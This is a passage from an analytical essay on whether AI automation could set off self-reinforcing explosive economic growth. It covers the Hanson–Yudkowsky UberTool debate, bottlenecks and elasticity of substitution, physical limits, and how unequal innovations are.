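The loop sustains itself when 7.6f is greater than 1, which means f must be above 13%. The close match with the published threshold is partly luck, because this calculation is rough. For example, it gives a task in chip research five times the weight of a task in final production, while Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about ten. But the threshold is low in both calculations mainly because chip research has become harder very slowly relative to the progress it made, so extra effort there has a large effect.

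This also makes the threshold sensitive to one estimate, β for chips. If it were 1 instead of 0.2, the sum would be 3.6f and the threshold would rise to 28%. The estimate of 0.2 comes from the decades of Moore's law, and nobody knows whether the returns to chip research will be as good in future.

As automation increases, the growth rate rises slowly at first and then very fast, as it did with two factors. Davidson and colleagues calculate that 8% automation would double the long-run growth rate, and that another five percentage points would make growth explosive. Just past that threshold, output might still take many decades to diverge.

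In a much faster scenario, where AI did all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, output in the model would reach infinity within six years. This is partly because of recent trends. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. In the simplified sum, full automation of software research contributes 1 and the other sectors add about 0.3, so the total passes the threshold. With β = 2 for software, software contributes only 0.5, and the total of 0.8 falls short. The six-year scenario therefore depends heavily on the value of β for software, while the 13% threshold hardly depends on it. Records from inside AI laboratories are the best place to look for this value.

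Both results also assume that a given percentage increase in AI labour has the same percentage effect however abundant AI labour becomes. This rules out bottlenecks, where tasks that only people can do limit progress. The economists accept that bottlenecks matter and show that fast enough automation of new tasks could outweigh them.

Trammell and Korinek reviewed the case in which machines can do essentially all work. They found that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. The table is consistent with this. Production contributes f, which reaches 1 only when machines do everything. Research outside software and chips contributes at most 0.6, so it can't sustain a loop by itself even if machines do all of it. The combination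 of loops, especially the loop through chips, makes explosive growth possible at low levels of automation.

### Why small explosions fizzle and the world keeps growing

Economists tend to be suspicious of self-reinforcing gains. In a 2013 Econlib post, Bryan Caplan was surprised that Hanson, a fellow economist, took superintelligence so seriously. One of Caplan's reasons was that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. Hanson largely agreed and explained the intuition for non-economists in *Value Explosions Are Rare*.

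Hanson starts from diminishing returns, which he considers the norm. Having a little more of one thing sometimes makes it easier to get more of another, but he thinks this is rare and nearly always holds only within a limited range. A firm may hope that one new feature will attract customers, whose money will pay for the next feature, and so on until profits are growing very fast. A runner may hope that winning one race will bring the confidence and allies to win bigger ones. Hanson says such feedback does happen, but it soon weakens.

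He concludes from this that a small gain is rarely worth much more than it seems. If someone asks for money by claiming that a product will start explosive growth, the investor should ask for concrete signs that this case is an exception. A large imagined payoff isn't enough reason to invest, since anyone can imagine one.

Hanson allows two kinds of exception. The first is destruction, which often leads to more destruction, as when one broken part wrecks a car or a small fire burns down a house. The second is the world as a whole, where improving all the little things has usually made it easier to improve them further. Hanson calls this effect remarkably robust for humans, though he says he wishes he had a better model of it.

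The arithmetic of weak links provides part of such a model. Suppose one of the ten factors improves by 1%. This speeds up each of the other nine by 0.1%, and their combined gains then speed up the first by only 0.09%. If all ten improve by 1%, each gets 0.9% from the rest. Someone studying any single product would find almost no feedback and correctly conclude that investing in it wouldn't start an explosion. But the feedback would be ten times as strong for the group as a whole. Hanson's rule and his exception can therefore both hold in the same economy.

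But evidence on research productivity suggests that a given number of researchers in the United States now add less to productivity than they used to, even in absolute terms. If improvement has still become easier for the world as a whole, that is largely because the world has more people, a larger share of them in research, and more wealth to support them. Feedback between technologies may have greatly slowed the decline in research productivity, but on this evidence it didn't prevent it.

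### UberTool and the computer mouse

In November 2008, Hanson used an imaginary company to ask whether a small group could ever have a feedback loop of its own. UberTool Corp chooses a set of tools useful for improving one another and spends millions on rapid rounds of improvement. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main advances secret, and it plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers what would persuade them, as venture capitalists, that this plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the tools would have to rank with the first animal brains or human brains, and that even tools on the level of farming would fall short.

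The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it of anyone Hanson knew. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would improve quickly, with each version helping his team make the next. The team pursued this for years, and in 1968 it demonstrated a mouse, working hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart never claimed that his group would take over the world, but it had an early start on computers, the century's most powerful invention, and a plan for using tools to improve tools.

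Engelbart's team didn't get far ahead of anyone. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson noted that the team's tools didn't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that seeing modern software back then would have helped Engelbart much. Hanson argued that besides a few key insights, most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

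Eleven days later, Yudkowsky gave a different explanation, that Engelbart's tools were "insufficiently recursive". A word processor makes it easier to cut and paste, but most of the work of writing is thinking up good sentences and arguments, which the software doesn't help with. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% would be only 2%. And only the part of that improvement that helps people make better tools can lead to further improvements. The feedback would have been stronger if every click of the mouse had raised the user's IQ by one point.

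Yudkowsky also pointed out that a small team makes only a small part of the technology it uses. If a team creates 1% of the progress it depends on, a 50% improvement in its own productivity speeds up that progress by 0.5%. Engelbart needed chips from outside firms and electricity from a power company, and his private improvements couldn't make either better. If a whole industry's feedback loop turns a gain of 1% into a further 0.8%, a team that does a hundredth of the work gets back only about 0.008%. Yudkowsky concluded that computer mice did spread around the world, but through a broad, slow series of improvements, each leading to others, that became part of ordinary economic growth.

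Hanson questioned why Yudkowsky counted only changes to the architecture of the mind as recursive. Many important innovations let people deliberately change something they had previously had to accept, and each one makes it easier to improve everything else. Yudkowsky had suggested that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage, which Hanson found far too low for modern office workers, including those who make computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is the gains people can reinvest in still better tools, not the total gain in productivity. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

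In the two-factor model, s is the help that returns to research. Yudkowsky was right that s is the relevant quantity and that a very useful tool can have a small s. Hanson was right that s is above zero for many ordinary inventions, so recursion is a matter of degree. Their explanations of Engelbart's failure are also more similar than they seem. If tools need thousands of insights from outsiders, most of the feedback loop runs outside any one team, which is nearly what Yudkowsky said about the missing 99%.

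But Engelbart's career is weak evidence for either of them. He ran out of money and didn't try to keep his tools secret, so nobody knows how a well-funded, secretive version of his project would have done. One team's failure also can't show how often such plans would succeed.

They disagreed more deeply about whether an AI could itself do the work that others do in the feedback loop. Yudkowsky said the situation would be different if the UberTool were a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work done elsewhere. He added that this kind of independence comes in degrees. A machine might make 25%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive chip made by someone else. Hanson asked what made a small team with a self-improving AI more plausible than UberTool. He still disputed the AI scenario years later in *The Age of Em*, in a passage reproduced in *Hanson on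 intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

Part of Hanson's doubt came from his view of intelligence. In a 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, he suggested that the brain consists of many modules, and that the more modules a system has, the less improving any one of them raises its overall performance. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones and that he expected the same of intelligence. If that is right, a self-improving AI would resemble the group of ten weakly linked factors, and its developers would have to improve nearly all of its parts to get a strong feedback loop. General-purpose AI models have since learned to do a wide range of tasks, which counts against the strongest form of this view but doesn't settle how much each improvement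 helps with the next.

### Links between fields in the patent record

Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations give some idea of how much fields depend on one another. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, used 1.8 million US patents to map which classes of technology cite which others. They combined the pattern of citations from 1975 to 1994 with the growth of patenting in the cited fields to predict patenting after 1995. Fields tended to produce more patents when the fields they relied on had recently produced more.

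Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) tested the same idea in *Technological Interdependencies Predict Innovation Dynamics*, using US patents from 1836 to 2017. They forecast how fast each field's patents would grow, with and without information about the fields it cites. Including that information improved the forecasts by about 20% on average, even when the forecasts used only data from before the forecast period.

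These results support the premise that technologies help one another improve. The forecasting test is stronger evidence because a model can fit past data by accident. Neither result fully isolates cause and effect. Cheap computers or a surge in demand could raise patenting in several linked fields at slightly different times, making the fields appear to influence one another through the network. Citations also miss help that patents don't record, such as a better microscope or a well-trained graduate.

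To find out which side of the threshold the economy is on, researchers would need to compare the strength of these links with β in each field, and patent counts measure both poorly. The links may also change over time. Fort and colleagues suggested, for example, that US firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. The same weakening would reduce growth more in a tightly linked economy. In the two-factor example, a drop in s from 0.5 to 0.4 would lower long-run growth from 4% to 3.3%, while a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 would halve it, from 20% to 10%.

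## What mutes a feedback loop

In the two-factor model, a 1% gain in software speeds up chip research by the same percentage however good the software already is. In practice, the effect of one factor on another often weakens as the first improves, and sometimes a gain in one carries over only partly to the other from the start. Some of these muting effects lower the growth rate but leave growth exponential, while others turn acceleration into a slowdown or impose a ceiling.

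### Bottlenecks

Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, designing products and making them, and design becomes much faster and therefore cheaper. The benefit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which people shift towards one thing when it becomes 1% cheaper relative to another. If the elasticity is above 1, the two things are substitutes, like bus and train travel, and people spend a larger share of their money on whichever gets cheaper. If it is below 1, they are complements, and design takes up a smaller share of spending as it gets cheaper, because a design is worth little until someone builds the product.

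With an elasticity of 0.5, output is 2/(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the amounts of design and manufacturing. If both start at 1, output is 1. Raising design to 10 increases output to 1.8, and even an infinite amount of design would increase it only to 2. The same formula gives a traveller's average speed over two legs of equal length, so going ten times as fast on one leg makes the whole trip only 1.8 times as fast.

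At the start, a 1% gain in design raises output by 0.5%, so design has an influence of 50%. After design has improved tenfold, its influence is only 9%. A feedback loop can weaken itself in this way. If the loop through design at first turned a 1% gain into a further 1.5%, it would now produce less than 0.3%, and growth that had been accelerating would slow.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after one task improves tenfold | Output if that task becomes infinite | Influence of that task after the tenfold gain |
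|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 9% |
| 1 | 3.2 | infinite | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | infinite | 76% |

Output has a ceiling only if the other task never improves. If design improves by 10% a year and manufacturing by 1%, with an elasticity of 0.5, output grows by 5.5% a year at first, 1.9% after 25 years and 1.1% after 50. Its growth rate falls towards that of the slower task.

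In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how this affects prices, an effect now known as Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many players today as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where output per worker has multiplied, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. In the example above, manufacturing takes half of all spending at first and 90% after 25 years.

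Computers show the same pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* by Jones and Tonetti (2026) reports that computers' share of US business income rose to 4.3% in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has increased enormously. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's remark that the computers on people's desks have 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive.

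Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treated AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over tasks from people. Automation increases the number of tasks that machines do, while Baumol's effect reduces the share of spending on each of them. These two effects can roughly cancel, so an economy can keep automating for a long time while its growth rate and the share of income going to machines stay about the same. In their model, growth can still explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research.

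Jones and Tonetti call such bottlenecks "weak links". They assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, because estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are mostly below 1 and the elasticity between single tasks should be lower still. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so at this elasticity infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly half of everything people are paid to do, would raise output by just under a fifth. But with an elasticity of 0.75, the same change would more than triple output. The result therefore depends heavily on the elasticity between tasks, which nobody has measured directly.

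### When machines reach the remaining tasks

These calculations keep the set of automated tasks fixed and everyone in their original job. If designers whose work has been automated can move into manufacturing, the ceiling in the two-task example rises from 2 to 4. With 95% of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling rises from about 4 to 72. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes this movement of labour, which is one reason its figures are so much larger. Retraining takes time, so the lower figures are a better guide to the first few years and the higher ones to the long run.

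The ceiling also rises each time machines take over another task. If machines do their share at negligible cost and people move freely, the ceiling grows each year by the automation rate divided by one minus the elasticity. The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Jones and Tonetti put it at about 1.7% for US business since 1950, so the ceiling rises by 2.4% a year. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year.

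On this account, growth was steady because machines took over a steady percentage of the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, with machines still improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. But they measured automation by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. If the true rate was half their estimate, other sources would have to explain about half of the growth in adjusted labour productivity. The steady automation rate also needs explaining.

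In their model, growth can accelerate without limit only if, roughly, the ceiling set by the bottleneck rises faster than total output, whose growth they put at 3% a year. They assume that people get better at the remaining tasks by 0.5% a year. In US business, automation adds 2.4%, so the ceiling rises by 2.9% a year, just short of the threshold. If machines everywhere improved as they have in the computer industry, where the automation rate was about 4%, the total would be 6.2%.

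| | Machines improve as in US business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the feedback loop (threshold: 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person, 2040 | a little above 2% | almost 10% |
| Long run, if machines eventually do every task | explosive, but not this century | infinite income before 2060 |
| Long run, if 3% of tasks always need people | falls to 0.5% | falls to 0.5% |

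Even the fast case takes about forty years to reach infinity, because growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear. In the slow case, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than on the old 2% path. In the three versions of the slow case, people always keep some tasks, lose all of them at a finite date, or lose them gradually forever. These versions look the same for the next 75 years, so growth statistics would be little help in telling which one was true.

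The results are also sensitive to their inputs. A loop strength of 0.95 is so close to the threshold of 1 that small changes in the estimates would push it over. About a month after the paper, Jones (2026) presented slides titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that already put growth in the fast case at 13% in 2040.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even this is too slow and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The post forecasts robots that can do general human labour around the end of this decade, whereas the slow case implies they will arrive in the 2040s or later. It also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour.

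That is right about human labour, since a task that machines do well no longer has to wait for people. But the elasticity would still matter for whatever became scarce next, and in the post's own forecast, energy limits growth after 2030. The forecast extrapolates from AI's progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones, and its date is a guess. One general-purpose machine could take over many tasks at once, which would break the steady pattern of the past.

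### Parts that have to change together

Progress is also slower when the parts of a single product depend on each other. For example, a factory might replace the forklift that moves boxes across a room with a conveyor belt. If the factory also has to rearrange its shelves and packing line to fit the belt, the change pays off only if the combined cost of all three falls.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a model of this, which they published in its final form in 2011. A technology consists of many components, each with its own cost. At each attempt, engineers pick a component at random and change it, which affects d components, including the one they picked. All d get new random costs, and the engineers keep the change only if their combined cost falls. After many attempts, t, cost follows

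cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component.

With γ = 1, new costs are spread evenly over a range. If d is 1, halving a component's cost makes it half as likely to improve at the next attempt. If d is 3, halving the combined cost makes an improvement only an eighth as likely, because three random costs must now add up to less than half the earlier total. Doubling the total number of attempts cuts the cost in half with d = 1, but with d = 3 it cuts the cost by only about 20%, a common figure in industrial data.

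This is Wright's law with w = 1/(γd), so in Jones's equation β equals γd. Research therefore gets harder faster when parts depend more on each other. If the total number of attempts grows by 20% a year, cost falls by 17% a year with d = 1, 6% with d = 3 and 3% with d = 6. Progress is slower with a higher d, but it is still exponential and has no ceiling. The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate, so engineers can add parts without slowing later progress if they keep those parts independent.

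In real designs, some components have more connections than others. The component that is hardest to improve eventually makes up most of a product's cost, and the product can then improve only as fast as that component. In the model, such products go long periods without progress and then suddenly become much cheaper, whereas products with several equally slow components improve more smoothly.

Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the main prediction on 27 technologies whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They counted how often patents used six words, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", that tend to appear when changing one part causes trouble in another. Technologies whose patents used these words less tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was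 0.56, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Word counts are a crude measure, and inventors in different fields may describe problems differently.

There is a physical reason to expect the pattern, however. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney, who pointed out that chips process information at very low power, so designers can keep one part from disturbing the next. Machines that handle a lot of power need closely matched parts, and they produce heat and other side effects that designers must manage. This may partly explain why chip research got harder so slowly relative to its progress.

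### Delays in building and experimenting

A new chip design does nothing for the next one until a factory has made the chips, and a new drug has to go through trials. Such delays slow a fast feedback loop much more than a slow one. Suppose that each gain takes five years to contribute to further gains. With continuous compounding, a loop that would grow by 5% a year without the delay still grows by 4.1%, while one that would grow by 100% a year grows by only 27%. The faster loop then grows less than seven times as fast as the slower one, instead of twenty times as fast.

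A fixed delay also rules out infinite growth at a finite date. If today's progress depends on the level of technology five years ago, technology can't become infinite today unless it was already infinite then. Growth can still accelerate without limit. This constraint weakens if better technology shortens the delay, for example when engineers replace a physical test with a simulation.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that if AI could replace human workers, delays of a few years in investment would reduce growth only slightly, and only much longer delays would prevent growth of 30% a year. The fastest precedent they give is China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. They think it plausible that this pace could double if AI also helps build factories and power stations. That is a guess, since no large economy has expanded them so fast.

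### Saturated demand and rivals

Cheaper production also produces less feedback when customers already have nearly enough of a product. In the earlier example of Wright's law, the loop needed sales to rise by about 3.1% for each 1% fall in cost. If households buy only 0.2% more salt when it gets 1% cheaper, the salt industry gets almost no feedback. But households spend the money they save on other goods, so saturation in one market need not slow the whole economy. Saturation would cap economic growth only if people stopped wanting more of anything.

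Demand can also create a bottleneck if customers insist on human work. Erdil and Besiroglu mention chess, where computers play better than any human but people still pay to watch human champions. If people accept only human work for a tenth of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, unlimited machine labour on the other tasks could still raise output about 2,000-fold. If the share is a quarter and the elasticity is one third, output rises only eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider these second figures pessimistic, but Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity is even lower.

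Competition can cancel a firm's advantage. Suppose two firms share a market in proportion to the quality of their products. If one improves its product by 20%, its share rises from 50% to about 55%, and the extra profit can pay for more research. Once its rival catches up, both are back at 50%. The first firm loses the extra profit that drove its feedback loop, but every customer now has a product that is 20% better.

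Rivalry therefore tends to stop any one firm from pulling ahead, but it may speed up the industry as a whole. It slows total progress when firms spend their effort on lawsuits or on copying one another. Research that mainly takes business from rivals falls somewhere between speeding up progress and slowing it. Ando, Bessen and Wang suspected that this kind of research had become more common in US manufacturing.

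Governments can also react to fast growth by restricting it. During the Industrial Revolution, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and England had abandoned the rules by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu take this as a sign that rules against very profitable technologies tend to fail. But this is only one case, and England was trying to keep a technology from foreigners. A government that wants to slow a technology at home can inspect the factories and data centres that use it.

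### Physical inputs and physical limits

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) applies the logic of bottlenecks to intelligence. It divides the economy into a physical sector, which includes trucks, machines and human hands, and an intelligence sector, which includes everything people or AI can do remotely. Smarter control can make a car factory faster and less wasteful, but the factory still needs steel and machines. If the two sectors are complements and the physical one stays fixed, adding more AI can only raise output toward a ceiling. The paper calls this "intelligence saturation".

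The model's baseline elasticity between the sectors is 0.6, a figure borrowed from estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing because nobody has measured the elasticity between these two sectors. If the elasticity is above 1, the ceiling disappears. Even at 0.6, the ceiling may be high. If both sectors start at the same level and the physical sector has its baseline weight of one fifth, infinite intelligence raises output about elevenfold. With a weight of one third, the increase is about fivefold. The weight is illustrative, so the model supports the existence of a ceiling much better than any particular height.

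Some of their evidence also has other possible explanations. They cite a US survey from 2024 in which generative AI saved 1.4% of work time across all workers, and a Danish study in which users saved about 3%. Such small savings are consistent with saturation, but they could also mean that the early chatbots were limited or that firms had barely started to use them. The decline in research productivity is also consistent with saturation, but a shortage of easy ideas would produce the same decline.

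The most important assumption is that physical inputs stay fixed. In the United States, capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, and if the limit set by physical inputs rises at that pace, it slows growth without stopping it. Kording and Marinescu note that the price of industrial robots fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in thirty years, while the price of a given AI task was halving roughly every six months, which supports their view that physical work will lag behind. But if AI helps to design and run robot factories, the physical sector becomes part of the feedback loop, and its past growth rate is a poor guide to its future growth.

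Physical resources ultimately limit economic growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that humanity uses about a thousandth of the solar power that reaches the Earth, and that buildings and cities cover 1.5% of habitable land. If each unit of output always needed the same amount of energy and land, the economy could grow about 67-fold before it ran out of land and a thousandfold before it ran out of sunlight. It would reach these limits in about 210 and 350 years at 2% growth, or in about 16 and 26 years at 30% growth.

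Limits this distant can't explain why growth has been steady so far, because a limit has little effect until growth brings us fairly close to it. They also leave room for very fast growth, but only briefly unless each unit of output comes to need fewer resources. Practical shortages could appear much earlier, because few places would let builders cover most of their land, and power stations take years to build however much sunlight there is.

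### Do muting effects always win?

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that self-improving systems are common but always run into bottlenecks or provoke reactions that hold them back. An investor who gets richer also spends more, for example. Science builds on its own results, yet exponentially growing effort has produced only about linear progress. Bryan Caplan similarly objects to superintelligence on the grounds that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off.

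*Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* models how the burden of knowledge can cause such levelling off. Even when accumulated knowledge makes both learning and discovery easier, growth in the model is exponential only at first and then approaches a ceiling. But the ceiling depends on the assumptions that learning always takes some effort and that each learner can put in only so much. If people specialize, or machines store and use the knowledge, no single person has to learn it all.

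"Eventually" doesn't specify when growth will level off or at what height, so the claim is as weak a forecast as the one that all exponentials become S-curves. The US economy is full of feedback loops, and its income per person has grown for 150 years without levelling off. Chollet's example of science also shows less than he claims. Linear progress from growing effort is evidence of diminishing returns with human researchers, whose numbers don't rise automatically when science advances, but it doesn't show what would happen if they did.

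Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI able to do most human work would cause explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30% a year. They considered five unlikely to prevent it: regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI systems too unreliable to use widely, and errors in official statistics. They considered the other four very unlikely to do so: unexpectedly hard research, a preference for human-made goods, the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth, and fundamental physical limits.

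Yet Erdil and Besiroglu put the overall chance of explosive growth this century, given such AI, at only about even. Many weak objections can add up, since if each of the nine had an independent 7% chance of being decisive, at least one would be decisive about half the time. They think the objections are correlated, which lowers the combined chance, but they also allow for the risk of applying growth models far outside the conditions that economists have tested.

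Their case depends mostly on the fact that people can invest in more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. AI that replaced workers would remove this difference. They calculate from Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the US economy that growth would then accelerate if a 1% increase in all the inputs that investment can expand raised output by more than 0.68%. Duplicating every factory, office and worker should nearly double output, so they think the economy would probably exceed this threshold.

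But this figure can change as the economy grows, so an economy could pass the test at first and fail it later. Land and energy may matter little today and still become the main constraint if they are complements to everything else, just as the slow task in the two-task example went from half of all spending to 90%. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this. Their only historical evidence is that growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the early agricultural era, with slow population growth as the one new bottleneck. From this they derive a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold, which they then reduce on other grounds. The 40% is a rough estimate because it rests on a single past event.

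Both sides of the debate over AI and growth accept that bottlenecks exist. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of their disagreement to how seriously they take them. They disagree most about whether the scarce inputs stay outside the feedback loop. Chollet and Caplan expect that something essential always will. Kording and Marinescu assume so by holding physical inputs fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to bring labour, the most important input, into the loop, and Jones and Tonetti leave open whether the last tasks will ever enter it. The elasticity of substitution determines how much an input outside the loop limits growth, but it matters much less once all the important inputs are inside.

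Past automation partly supports both sides. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines did a third of the tasks in US business in 1950 and about four fifths by 2023. So automation does remove bottlenecks, but it has done so too slowly for growth to accelerate sharply. The clearest sign of a change would be a lasting rise in the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Machines should then also earn a growing share of income. Capital's share did rise from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, but higher profit margins could have caused that without faster automation.

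## Why jumps are rare, and when they happen

Bottlenecks stop a gain in one factor from speeding up the whole economy. A large enough gain could still cause a surge, but the argument's third premise is that no single innovation is large relative to the whole economy.

Suppose a technology that improves by 2% a year becomes 50% better overnight and then returns to its old pace. Its level has jumped by about 20 years of progress, but its growth rate is unchanged. If its growth rate had doubled to 4% instead, it would be only 2% ahead of its old trend after a year and would take 21 years to get 50% ahead. The third premise applies mainly to jumps in level.

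### The averaging argument

Hanson (2022) argues in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* that innovation looks smooth on the largest scales because it consists of many small, fairly independent lumps. Bigger lumps are rare and move the overall curve only slightly. He makes an exception for "meta-innovation" (better ways to create and spread innovations), which he thinks has come in a few huge lumps that changed the growth rate.

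Suppose an economy makes N independent innovations a year, and their sizes vary with a standard deviation equal to the average size. The yearly total grows in proportion to N, but its standard deviation grows only with √N, because larger and smaller innovations partly offset each other. Relative to the total, the fluctuation is 1/√N, or 1% when N = 10,000. An economy that grows by 2% a year on average would then grow by between 1.98% and 2.02% in about two years out of three.

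This calculation fails if a few innovations are vastly larger than the rest. Gabaix (2011) worked out this case for firms of unequal size in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, and the same mathematics applies to innovations. If sizes follow a Pareto distribution with exponent a, the largest of N innovations is typically about N^(1/a) times the smallest. If a is above 1, the total grows in proportion to N, so the largest innovation's share shrinks as N^(1/a − 1). When a is between 1 and 2, the fluctuations shrink at the same rate. For a = 1.5 this is N^(−1/3), or about 5% when N = 10,000. For a = 1 the fluctuations shrink only as 1/ln N.

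| Innovations a year | Thin tail | Pareto, a = 1.5 | Pareto, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 22% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 7% |

These figures leave out constant factors, so they are more reliable for comparing rows than columns. If a is below 1, averaging over more innovations does not smooth out jumps. With a = 0.7, the total is on average only about 3.3 times the largest single innovation, whether there are a thousand or a billion of them.

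Gabaix's evidence suggests that real economies are less smooth than the number of firms implies. A typical firm's productivity growth varies by about 12% from year to year. With a million equally large firms, total output would vary by only 0.012%. But the 100 largest US firms have sales worth about 29% of GDP, and with actual firm sizes the predicted variation in economy-wide productivity growth is 0.63%. In a small country, a single firm can noticeably affect national growth. Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's GDP growth in 2000. Even so, independent yearly fluctuations of 0.63% average out to about 0.13% over 25 years, too little to disturb a long-run trend.

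The innovations also have to be independent. If the sizes of each pair have a correlation of 0.01, the fluctuation with 10,000 innovations rises from 1% to 10%, and adding more innovations hardly reduces it. Anything that helps many inventors at once, such as a new instrument or a boom in research funding, creates such a correlation.

Slow adoption makes jumps less likely. An innovation that eventually makes the economy 10% more productive, but takes 40 years to spread, adds about 0.24% a year. Electricity could therefore have a large effect on the economy without causing a visible jump. Growth can be smooth even when some innovations are large, as long as the large ones spread slowly.

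### How unequal innovations are

Innovations vary greatly in value. Across eight datasets on inventions from firms and universities, the most valuable tenth earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns. Whether innovations still average out to steady growth depends on the tail of the distribution, which is hard to measure because it contains so few cases.

*The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2004) estimated the exponent a from patent citations and from financial returns. The citation data covered European and US patents, including a small set on CT scanners. The returns data came from surveys of patent holders in the Netherlands and Britain and from Harvard University's licence income. The exponent was between 3 and 5 for citations but about 0.7 for returns. Fluctuations therefore shrink as 1/√N if innovations are measured by citations, but don't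 shrink at all if they are measured by returns.

Neither returns nor citations measure how much an innovation adds to productivity. Returns go to the owner and depend on market power and timing as well as the quality of the idea. Citation counts give a reference to a minor detail the same weight as one to the central idea. The true exponent for contributions to growth could lie between the two estimates or outside them.

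Researchers also disagree about the shape of the tail. A survey of German patent holders found that a lognormal distribution fitted the most valuable patents better than a Pareto distribution did. A lognormal has a finite variance, so averaging works eventually, but it may take a very large number of innovations. If a patent one standard deviation above the median on a logarithmic scale is worth 7.4 times the median, the total value of 10,000 patents fluctuates by about 7%. If such a patent is worth 20 times the median, the total fluctuates by about 90%.

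If innovations' contributions to productivity had an exponent of 0.7 and took effect immediately, the largest innovation of each year would often supply a third or more of that year's growth, and growth rates would vary greatly from year to year. They don't, which is some indirect evidence that either innovations differ less in what they add to productivity than in what they earn, or slow adoption hides the differences.

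### Jumps in the historical record

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps by comparing each new record with the earlier trend and calculating how many years early it had arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, a 95-year discontinuity. The researchers counted discontinuities of at least ten years and classed those of 100 years or more as large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

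The cases in AI Impacts (2019) came from about ninety suggestions, many of them from social media, a bounty on its website and image searches for abrupt graphs. The researchers were looking for jumps and had no formal procedure for choosing among the suggestions, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general.

A study of 38 trends found 88 discontinuities, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. These came from 63 events, ten of which produced jumps that were both large and robust.

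| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
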